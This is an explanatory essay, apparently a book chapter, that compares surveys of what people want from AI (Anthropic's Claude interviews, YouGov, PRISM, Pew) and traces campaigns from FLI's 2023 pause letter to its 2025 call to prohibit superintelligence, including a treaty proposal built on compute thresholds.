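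People ranking the futures in the 2017 survey could not choose one in which a treaty prohibited superintelligence. Tegmark considers the wish to keep technology roughly as it is, and responds with the "1984" scenario. He argues that only a global totalitarian state could make everyone give up a powerful technology, because any country that refused would grow rich and strong enough to take over, as Britain did when it defeated China in the First Opium War. But countries have agreed to give up particular technologies without a world police force, including the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be much more tempting than those chemicals, so a ban might still fail. Even so, a treaty belonged on the list, and in 2025 FLI itself called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support.

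Tegmark replies that he never meant the list to be complete. He calls many of the scenarios thin on detail and wanted to start a conversation. That is a fair defense of a book, where a reader can think of a thirteenth scenario, but it is less convincing for a survey that reports which of the 12 scenarios people prefer.

The scenarios also bundle features that don't have to go together. The egalitarian utopia combines a world without superintelligence with the abolition of property, a guaranteed income and brain implants. A shopkeeper who wants no superintelligence but would like to keep her shop has no good option. If she picks the egalitarian utopia, she appears to be voting against private property.

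Some bundling is realistic, since technology and economics affect each other. For example, property could hardly become unimportant until machines made most goods very cheap. The survey also asked about superintelligence, control and consciousness separately, but separate questions don't show the trade-offs that made the scenarios useful. Researchers can measure trade-offs with a conjoint experiment, in which they show people pairs of futures with randomly mixed features and ask which they prefer. Four features with two versions each make 16 possible futures. After enough choices, the researchers can estimate how much each feature matters and whether people would accept more surveillance in return for keeping humans in control.

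Critics also object that the exercise takes superintelligence for granted. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review in the *New Left Review*, Impett complains that Tegmark shows no interest in the practical difficulties of building it and gives more detail about the Milky Way than about machine learning or its role in global capitalism. Progress since then has greatly weakened the engineering complaint. The complaint about capitalism still has some force, because Tegmark includes several economic systems in his scenarios but says little about how today's companies and governments would reach any of them.

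Other lists assume less about how far AI will advance. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, includes a world where AI progress fizzles out, one where AI changes society about as much as earlier technological revolutions did, and "Singularia", where self-improving AIs act like benevolent gods toward people. Of these three, only Singularia closely matches one of Tegmark's 12.

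Tegmark could answer that thinking about superintelligence doesn't mean expecting it. His first question does let people reject it, but those who do have only four scenarios left. One is a police state, another begins with mass murder, and in a third everyone dies. The only pleasant one is the egalitarian utopia, which Tegmark suspects would eventually produce a superintelligence anyway.

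## What do people say they want from AI?

Tegmark asked survey respondents to choose the kind of society they wanted. Other researchers have asked narrower questions about what AI could do for people, what people hope and fear, and how a chatbot should behave. People who already use AI mostly want better work, more time and an easier life, while Americans choosing from a list put curing disease first. Job loss is among the leading worries in nearly every study, especially in richer countries. But the answers depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

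### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude chatbot to be interviewed about AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

Claude conducted the interviews. Anthropic says researchers define a study's questions and goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude asks everyone the same main questions but adapts its follow-ups to the answers. The main question about hopes was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude also read the transcripts and put each person in the one category that best described what they wanted.

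| Main hope | Share | What people had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks to concentrate on harder, more valuable work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Growth, better mental or physical health, companionship |
| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, planning and everyday administration |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, hobbies and rest |
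| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income, investments or an escape from money troubles |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty, climate change or inequality |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting or expanding a business without a large team |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | A patient personal teacher |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making games, films, music or books |

The remaining 1 per cent or so did not describe a hope. Many people started by talking about productivity, and Claude then asked what being more productive would let them do. One office worker in Colombia had spent a Tuesday cooking with their mother instead of finishing tasks. This kind of question gets closer to what people care about but also moves the conversation from work to private life. Claude would probably have heard different hopes if it had asked what a more productive worker could do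 for the country.

Claude also asked people how AI might develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. Here one person could count in several categories, and people raised 2.3 worries on average, though about 11 per cent had none. The most common worries were unreliability (26.7 per cent), jobs and the economy (22.3 per cent), loss of human autonomy (21.9 per cent) and cognitive atrophy, meaning that people stop thinking for themselves (16.3 per cent). Only 6.7 per cent raised existential risk. About as many people thought AI was too restricted (11.7 per cent) as thought it was too agreeable (10.8 per cent), so a developer could not satisfy everyone just by loosening or tightening the rules.

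Hope and fear often came from the same experience. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. But people were usually more familiar with the benefits than with the harms. Of the people who mentioned learning as a benefit, 91 per cent had experienced it, while 46 per cent of those worried about cognitive atrophy had seen it first-hand. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average person to have seen it, presumably in their students.

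These percentages describe a self-selected group of people who had chosen to use Claude and then to talk to it for research. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 per cent of American adults used Claude and that 51 per cent used no chatbot at all. People who had tried Claude and found it useless had probably closed their accounts or ignored the invitation. Nearly half of the interviewees lived in North America or Western Europe. Anthropic acknowledges that active users are likely to be positive, and that asking about hopes before worries may have made the interviews more positive still.

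Claude's effect on the answers is harder to judge. Some people may have been too polite to criticise AI to an AI, while others may have been more open than they would be with a stranger. One graduate student had started telling Claude things they couldn't tell their partner. People who dislike talking to machines probably declined the invitation. Using Claude both to interview people and to sort their answers adds another risk. If Claude tends to see wishes as personal growth, that could affect both its follow-up questions and its sorting. Anthropic could test this by having people interview a random share of the participants and sort those transcripts without seeing Claude's categories.

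The counts also depend on what Claude looked for. Claude classified 27 per cent of people as worried about unreliability based on their answers to the question about worries, but 37 per cent discussed it as a harm somewhere in the interview.

### A survey of 52,000 Americans

Anthropic also paid for a survey that included people who don't use AI. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Anthropic weighted the answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education and race, and reported them in the first of a planned series called the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026).

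Respondents chose their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most common choice was curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's (48 per cent), followed by helping people with disabilities (36 per cent), and then technological progress and making life easier (23 per cent each). Therapy and reducing loneliness were at the bottom, so most Americans were not hoping for the companionship that some Claude users valued.

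The survey listed 20 possible harms from AI. Respondents marked the ones that concerned them and rated how worried they were, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried. Only three harms worried a majority: job loss (64 per cent), cognitive dependency (56 per cent) and misinformation (52 per cent). People were generally more concerned about criminals, governments or terrorists misusing AI than about AI "going rogue".

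Anthropic warns that the figures for hopes and fears are not comparable, so the 64 and 48 per cent do not show that Americans fear losing jobs more than they hope for cures. Each person could choose only three of the 17 hopes but could mark all 20 fears. The average hope could therefore get no more than 3/17, or about 18 per cent, and the 48 per cent for cures was far above that.

Job loss was the most common fear in every state, among Democrats (67 per cent) and Republicans (62 per cent), and in homes with and without children. The share who feared it was nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. People more familiar with AI seemed to worry less, since 54 per cent of those who used it daily at work feared job loss, compared with 70 per cent of those who didn't use it at all.

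However, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), based on interviews with Claude users, found more worry about displacement among those whose work AI had sped up the most. Both findings could be true. People who use AI may be more optimistic than people who avoid it, but a translator who sees it finish a day's work in ten minutes has reason to be nervous. Neither study shows that using AI changes how people feel, because people who were already worried may avoid it.

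People who worried about becoming cognitively dependent on AI mostly feared it as a future problem. The most worried were often those who used AI least. Only about a fifth of those who worried said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not.

Three quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as people at research. But even for the tasks they thought AI did best, such as research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work.

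The survey also asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. The most popular answers were making companies legally liable for harm (47 per cent chose it among their top three) and putting safety before growth (44 per cent). Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies, which include Anthropic, to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list.

The national margin of sampling error is only 0.6 percentage points. But YouGov's panelists signed up to answer surveys online, and even after weighting they may think differently about technology from other Americans. Anthropic also wrote the lists, so a hope it left out could not rank first.

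### What should a chatbot be like?

People who agree that AI should cure cancer may still disagree about how it should talk to them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied this using 1,500 answers from PRISM, an existing survey of English-speaking online workers. Respondents were asked to imagine giving an AI a set of core principles and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should and should not behave. Answers averaged 40 words.

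The researchers sorted the answers using a list of human values, recording whether each person wanted a value, rejected it or had mixed feelings. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49 per cent, followed by friendly helpfulness (23 per cent), usefulness and politeness (22 per cent each) and keeping people safe (21 per cent). Nobody asked for inner harmony or meaning in life, although personal transformation was the second most common hope among Claude users. PRISM's question was about how an AI should behave, not what it could do for someone.

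Most of those who wanted truth asked only for facts or accuracy. Among the rest, some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, and others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts. A smaller group referred to science or processes such as peer review. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and objected to political correctness or censorship.

These requests can conflict. Suppose three people ask whether a vaccine is safe. One wants to know what most experts think, another wants every view given equal weight, and the third suspects the experts are hiding something. No single answer will seem truthful to all three. One PRISM participant asked about COVID vaccines, received factually correct replies, and considered them propaganda.

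People can also miss errors they would object to. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one mistake. In two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. A company that trained its chatbot on such choices could make it less truthful, even though truthfulness is what users ask for most.

People disagreed more openly about other features. About 15 per cent mentioned how human the AI should seem. Of these, 57 per cent wanted it to seem human, 33 per cent did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Some wanted a warm, natural conversation, and one person asked for "false compassion" despite knowing that AI has no feelings. Others found humanlike AI creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships. About 11 per cent mentioned guardrails, the rules that stop a chatbot from producing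 harmful content. Of these, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent rejected them, often as censorship.

People often attached conditions to their requests, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it. This suggests that some disagreements are about the default setting. A chatbot that starts out formal and becomes chatty on request could suit people who prefer either style. It would be harder to satisfy both someone who wants no topic off limits and someone who wants the AI never to help terrorists.

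The exact percentages are uncertain, because sorting the answers took judgement. A second person independently sorted a tenth of them, and the two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two coders agree on 80 per cent of answers and chance alone would give 60 per cent, kappa is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.49 is moderate. A language model agreed with the human coder about as well, with a kappa of 0.55 on the same sample and 0.51 on the full set. However, the main coder had seen the model's results before finishing her own work, which may have raised their agreement.

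The two people disagreed particularly about friendly helpfulness, so its 23 per cent is less reliable, and the order of the values just below truthfulness could easily change. Truthfulness would probably stay first because its lead is so large. If two people agree only moderately on 40-word answers, Claude's sorting of whole interviews into nine categories probably also involves many judgements that could have gone either way.

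The answers also reflect what came to mind first. People may not mention what chatbots already do well, and those who ask for facts don't necessarily reject interpretation. The sample covered poorer countries thinly, with participants from only one country in Africa and two in South America.

### Influential people and the public

The people who shape AI may want different things from everyone else. To compare the two groups, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, recruited 330 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They matched the sample to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and balanced it politically. To represent the people who shape AI, they took hopes and fears from interviews with the 100 people Time magazine had named the most influential in AI in 2023, who included company founders, academics,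 artists and critics of the industry.

Participants first wrote down their own hopes and fears. They then looked through the influential people's views and voted on ten pairs of statements drawn from those views. In each pair, they chose the one that, ten years later, they would wish people had spent money on. The researchers combined the votes into a ranking of 20 hopes and 20 fears.

Upholding human rights came first, scientific breakthroughs second, and not letting AI operate without human oversight third. Preventing AI from destroying humanity was sixth. Removing bias from hiring was only 30th, and making AI development more inclusive and democratic was 33rd. Preventing strict regulation from slowing AI down came last.

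The researchers then measured how closely the priorities of different groups of influential people matched this ranking. They gave each statement a position from 0 (the public's top priority) to 1 (its lowest), then averaged the positions for each group, weighted by how often the group mentioned each statement. For example, a group that mentioned a statement at position 0.1 three times and one at 0.9 once would score (3 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.3. A score of 0 would mean complete agreement with the public, and chance would produce 0.5. Influential people under 38 came closest to the public, followed by academics and non-billionaires. Those over 38 were furthest away. Billionaires talked more about productivity and creativity, while members of the public worried about jobs and inequality.

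The two groups also had a lot in common. When people described their fears and hopes in their own words, reduced employment was the most common theme in both groups. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influential people emphasise regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money out of AI, but a comparison of priorities can't reveal motives. The public also wanted regulation, ranking clear objectives and strict guardrails fourth.

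Small differences in the ranking mean little. If all 330 people voted on ten pairs, each statement appeared about 165 times, so its share of wins has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. The participants had also just read the influential people's opinions and could rank only statements those people had made. The influential people had talked to journalists about their own work and had never answered the same questions, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing interviews with votes.

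The results on optimism are even less certain. Participants scored an average of 0.8 on a scale from −10 to 10, which Moreira and colleagues interpret as slightly more hope than fear. They describe the score as hope minus fear, but their printed formula subtracts hope from fear, which would make a positive score mean more fear than hope. They also report in one place that men were less hopeful than women and in another that men were more hopeful.

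### Why did curing disease come first in only one study?

Only 9.4 per cent of the Claude users mainly wanted AI to change society, a category that included curing disease. In the Public Record, 48 per cent of Americans had curing disease among their top three hopes. The questions were so different that the same person could have given both answers, so the figures don't show that Claude users are more selfish than other people.

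Claude asked what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal answer. Someone might ask for help with their tax return, even if they would give up that help for a cure for Alzheimer's. Claude users also had to think of their own answers, whereas the Public Record mentioned cancer and Alzheimer's to its respondents. Similarly, few Claude users brought up extinction, but preventing it came sixth out of 40 when Moreira and colleagues included it in a list.

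The results also depend on how many hopes a researcher records for each person. Suppose 10 people out of 100 put curing disease first, and another 38 put it second or third. A researcher who records only each person's main hope will report 10 per cent, while one who records the top three will report 48 per cent.

The categories add to the gap. A Polish software engineer hoped that AI would help find a cure for their daughter's neural disorder. Anthropic published this as an example of societal transformation, although the hope is also personal. Anthropic put other wishes about health under personal transformation, where about 8 per cent of people wanted help with their physical health.

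The answers could also differ because the studies sampled different people. Claude users already have practical uses for AI, so they can easily think of more. People who have never used a chatbot may know AI mainly from news about medicine or jobs. In the Public Record, people who used AI daily both at work and at home were more likely than others to be young, male, employed and college-educated. Older people may have more reason to think about Alzheimer's.

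A rough calculation suggests that the sample can't explain the whole gap. About 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots. If the wording made no difference and 9.4 per cent of all chatbot users would choose curing disease, about 85 per cent of non-users would have to choose it to reach 48 per cent overall (0.49 × 9.4 + 0.51 × 85 ≈ 48). That is hard to believe, so much of the difference must come from how Anthropic asked the question and counted the answers.

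In other surveys, people also answer differently about themselves and about society. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 American adults the same question about society, the average American and themselves. Almost half (48.6 per cent) thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, 34.7 per cent thought so for the average American, and 24.1 per cent for themselves. The share expecting benefits was about 25 per cent for both society and themselves. Among 5,119 adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues in February 2026, 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 31 per cent expected it to be bad for them personally.

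The same people answered both versions, so differences in who was asked can't explain these gaps. But the gaps are in what people expect from AI, not what they want from it. To measure how the question affects what people say they want, researchers could randomly ask half of a national sample what AI should do for them and the other half what it should do for society. They could also give some people in each half a list of answers and let the others answer freely. None of the four studies did this.

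The distinction between users and citizens suggests that both answers are useful. The interviews can help a company decide what its product should do for a tired parent, but they are a poor guide to how a government should divide its research budget, because the interviewers didn't ask about that.

### Richer and poorer countries

Independent polls can check some of Anthropic's findings, because they cover people who don't use AI and no AI company ran them. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a 2025 survey of 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States, mostly by phone or face to face, and surveyed Americans separately. Across the countries, a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. *Concern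 and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) adds that people who were more excited than concerned were not the largest group in any country.

Pew's next, bigger survey reached more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that people were also pessimistic about economic inequality. Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, notes that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones.

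Gallup results published in the same month seem much more positive. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries polled (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), although worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). The two polls need not conflict, since a person can like AI and still expect it to destroy jobs. Ipsos (2026) found that, on average across 32 countries, 52 per cent of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56 per cent were excited. Those figures add up to 108 per cent, so at least 8 per cent must have been both.

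Americans have become more worried about AI. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Most of that rise had happened by 2023, but concern among people under 30 has kept growing, to 55 per cent. The share of all adults expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026, and only 5 per cent expected more jobs.

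Worries about jobs followed the same pattern in the interviews with Claude users. In North America, about 25 per cent worried about jobs and the economy, and 8 per cent had no worries at all. In sub-Saharan Africa, both figures were 18 per cent. People in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America were more likely to want help with starting a business, often because investors and skilled staff were hard to find. Learning was the main hope for 14 per cent in Central Asia and 13 per cent in South Asia, compared with 8 per cent worldwide. In North America and Oceania, more people wanted help managing a busy life.

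One explanation is that people in poorer countries see AI as a way to get things they lack, such as a tutor or a business partner. Another is that AI hasn't affected their work much yet. Pew found in 2025 that about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. As AI spreads, attitudes in poorer countries could become more like those in richer ones. Or they might become more positive, because in many countries the people who had heard most about AI were more likely to be excited about it.

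National income doesn't fully explain how people feel about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 16 per cent of people in South Korea, a rich country, were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. In Brazil, a middle-income country, about half were. The interviews with Claude users found the opposite pattern, with Latin America among the most positive regions and East Asia about as negative as North America. These regions include many other countries, but the most likely reason for the difference is that Brazilians who use Claude are much keener on AI than other Brazilians.

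## Why did campaigners move from guiding AI to calling for limits on it?

Most of the surveys asked people what they wanted AI to do, but since 2023 campaigners have paid more attention to what companies should not build. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for no law, limit or delay in its 2015 open letter, and its 2017 Asilomar Principles only set conditions for developing superintelligence. By October 2025 it was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it would be safe and the public consented. FLI had given its main reason in 2023, when it wrote that AI companies were racing each other and not taking the care that the Asilomar Principles called for. It also found allies among unions, churches and politicians on the left and right, who had their own reasons for wanting limits.

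### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to include every key developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that would ensure any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

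The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" quoted the Asilomar principle that people should manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and said that "this level of planning and management is not happening". The Asilomar Principles had asked developers to be careful but let them carry on. The letter moved the burden of proof by calling for developers of powerful systems to wait until people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

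Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. FLI counted 27,565 by 5 May, and the total later passed 30,000, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The signatories included Russell, Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, three researchers at DeepMind, and Musk, who then started his own AI company. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

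FLI's staff wrote the text with advice from Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. At Asilomar the guests had voted on each sentence. Without a vote, FLI could make a much sharper demand, but a signature was weaker evidence of what the signatory believed. FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledged that some signatories did not agree with everything and that pranksters had added false names before the official release.

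The signatories wanted every developer to stop together because no developer had much reason to stop alone. Suppose two laboratories each value a joint pause at 3 points and a race at 1. If only one pauses, it gets nothing and the other gains a lead worth 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer 3. A verifiable agreement helps because each laboratory can promise to pause only for as long as the other does.

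FLI believed that the companies would welcome such an agreement, but no leading laboratory took up the proposal in 2023. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Hassabis has since said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and that Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

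Critics complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI replied that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. That was workable in principle, but OpenAI had not published how much computation it used for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have set the threshold without its help.

Others feared that rival countries would catch up during a pause. FLI answered that six months was too short for that, but conceded that the new regulators and other reforms would take longer than six months. The two replies are in tension, because a pause long enough to build new institutions would also give competitors more time.

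Some critics called the letter hype. FLI replied that AI systems could already compete with people at many tasks and that no natural law prevented further progress. It acknowledged that it might be wrong about how soon more general systems would arrive. Progress over the next three years has largely settled the dispute in FLI's favour.

The objection that such letters overlook present harms has held up better. FLI replied that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the effect on workers, and that it had supported laws such as the European Union's AI Act. It said people could work on both kinds of problem. The letter does raise propaganda and job losses, and its first footnote cites a paper on language models that Timnit Gebru co-wrote. But the main text doesn't mention bias or discrimination, and neither did the Asilomar Principles.

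The central demand would also do little about these harms. If a company's hiring program rejects applicants because of their race, a pause on training larger models would not stop it. The liability rules further down the letter might help those applicants, but few people remember the letter for them. Researchers have since run experiments on the separate question of whether warnings about future catastrophe draw attention away from present harms.

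### One sentence about extinction, May 2023

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety avoided most of these disputes by not proposing any policy. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The organisers kept the statement short because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create common knowledge, where everyone knows that others are worried and knows that the others know it too. The applause at Asilomar had done this for the people in the room, and a public list of names could do the same for everyone else.

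Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who headed the three companies that had stayed away from the pause letter, all signed. So did Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Bengio and Russell signed both documents.

Altman and the others could sign without changing what they did. A company head may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and also that the safest course is for his own company to build it first. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen even without him. If several people reason this way, each of them makes the race harder for the others to leave.

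Critics can make the charge about present harms against this sentence too. In their introduction, the organisers mention "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but the statement people signed was about extinction alone. The signatories did not rank extinction above discrimination or fraud, and calling something a global priority doesn't mean neglecting everything else. But governments have limited staff and money, so a new priority can displace an old one even if nobody intends it.

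The statement was most useful to later campaigners, who could use it to answer the accusation that only cranks worried about extinction. A company whose chief executive had signed it could not dismiss the risk as easily.

### A prohibition with two conditions, October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is almost as short as the Center for AI Safety's statement. Unlike that statement, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

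The pause letter had covered, for a fixed time, any model more powerful than one already on the market. The new statement covered a kind of system that did not yet exist and set no date. It therefore asked less of companies in the short run but much more in the long run.

FLI had also gathered a different group of people. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama; and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists five Nobel laureates, a retired head of the American armed forces, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. It lists no head of a leading AI company. The number of signatories has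 since reached 71,390, including 5,000 who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

FLI lists extinction last among its reasons, after people losing their economic role, losses of freedom, dignity and control, and threats to national security. A wide coalition needs a list like this because a trade unionist and a retired admiral can support the same prohibition without agreeing on which danger is the worst.

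Many signatories also argued that people can have most of what they want from AI without superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, wanted powerful tools that help to cure diseases but no autonomous machines smarter than people. This distinction lets campaigners support the cures that Americans chose most often in Anthropic's survey. Specialised tools may not deliver as much, however, because finding a new drug involves chemistry, statistics, planning and reading thousands of papers, and a system that does all of these well is already fairly general.

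The case for limits depends partly on how many lives a delay would lose. Suppose a safe superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year, but building it now might kill all eight billion people. A ten-year delay would lose 100 million lives, or 1.25 per cent of the population. On these numbers, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and thinks ten years of research could halve it should want to wait. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent should not, because even removing the risk entirely would save fewer people than the delay would lose. Longtermists, who also count future generations, would wait for a far smaller reduction in risk.

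*Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that experts had no consensus on when superintelligence would arrive, or whether it would. The White House was openly hostile to warnings about AI risk. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that the president's science adviser had recently dismissed existential risk, and that his AI adviser had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

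Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Drug regulation is a fair comparison, since a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe, and nobody calls this a ban. But drug companies know which trials they have to run and which agency will judge the results. FLI's statement specifies neither, so for a developer it would work like a ban until somebody did.

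### Who could say that the conditions are met?

People usually recognise scientific consensus afterwards rather than use it to decide when a law expires. Somebody would have to choose which scientists count. Researchers at AI companies know the most about the newest systems but have salaries and shares at stake, while a panel without them might not understand the systems it was judging.

Somebody would also have to decide how much agreement is enough. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Thirty-eight per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If consensus meant 90 per cent agreement, the threshold FLI used at Asilomar, and everyone in that group would vote no, at least 28 in every 100 researchers would have to change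 their minds. Some with lower estimates would probably vote no too, since even a 5 per cent chance of extinction is dangerous.

It is also unclear what evidence could persuade Scher and colleagues, who expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, the prohibition forbids the most informative experiment. Scientists would have to rely on theory and on tests of weaker systems, and some doubt would always remain about whether the results applied to more capable ones.

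FLI's 2025 statement requires agreement that superintelligence "will be done safely", but its wording in the 2026 declaration requires only agreement that it "can be". The change matters because a scientist might believe that a patient laboratory with unlimited time could build superintelligence safely, but that the companies now racing each other will not. She could then certify that the 2026 condition is met, but not the 2025 one.

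Public buy-in is at least easier to measure, through a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. FLI published a poll of Americans with its statement, but about 96 per cent of the people superintelligence could harm live in other countries. Poll answers also depend on the wording of the questions, and in an election people vote on AI together with taxes, immigration and other issues. Public consent may also change. Voters can repeal a law they regret, but they might not be able to switch off a superintelligence, so there is a case for requiring support that lasts for years.

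The two conditions complement each other because one concerns the size of the risk and the other whether people accept it. By asking for public consent, FLI answered part of Blue and Hogan's complaint that the public had no say at Asilomar, although the public still had no say in writing the statement.

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, later proposed that an independent authority judge the technical side. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, quotes a text by Aguirre under which developers could build more capable general systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough control over them. This is more like drug approval, since one body examines one developer's evidence. But the quoted passage doesn't require public buy-in, so a developer could go ahead with an approved system even if two-thirds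 of the public opposed it.

### How a prohibition might work

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that a moratorium would be difficult to carry out and that the statement gave no details on how to do it. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had reported from Asilomar, was among those who replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The Center for AI Safety summarised the exchange in its newsletter.

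Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted such details. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of the council that runs it. The coalition would limit training by the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, that a developer uses. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Companies had already released some models above the upper limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

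To catch cheating, the coalition would track AI chips. Nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small secret cluster would make slow progress. But developers can also train better models with the same computation by improving their algorithms, so the plan restricts some research as well. Those restrictions are much more intrusive, because inspectors cannot enforce them by counting chips.

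Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal people would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and authoritarian governments might abuse the system. They accept that the political will does not exist yet. They also estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

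Their plan addresses Ball's first complaint better than his second. It includes thresholds, inspectors and a draft treaty, but it depends on two rival governments letting each other's inspectors into their most valuable computing centres.

### Unions, churches and conservatives in New Orleans

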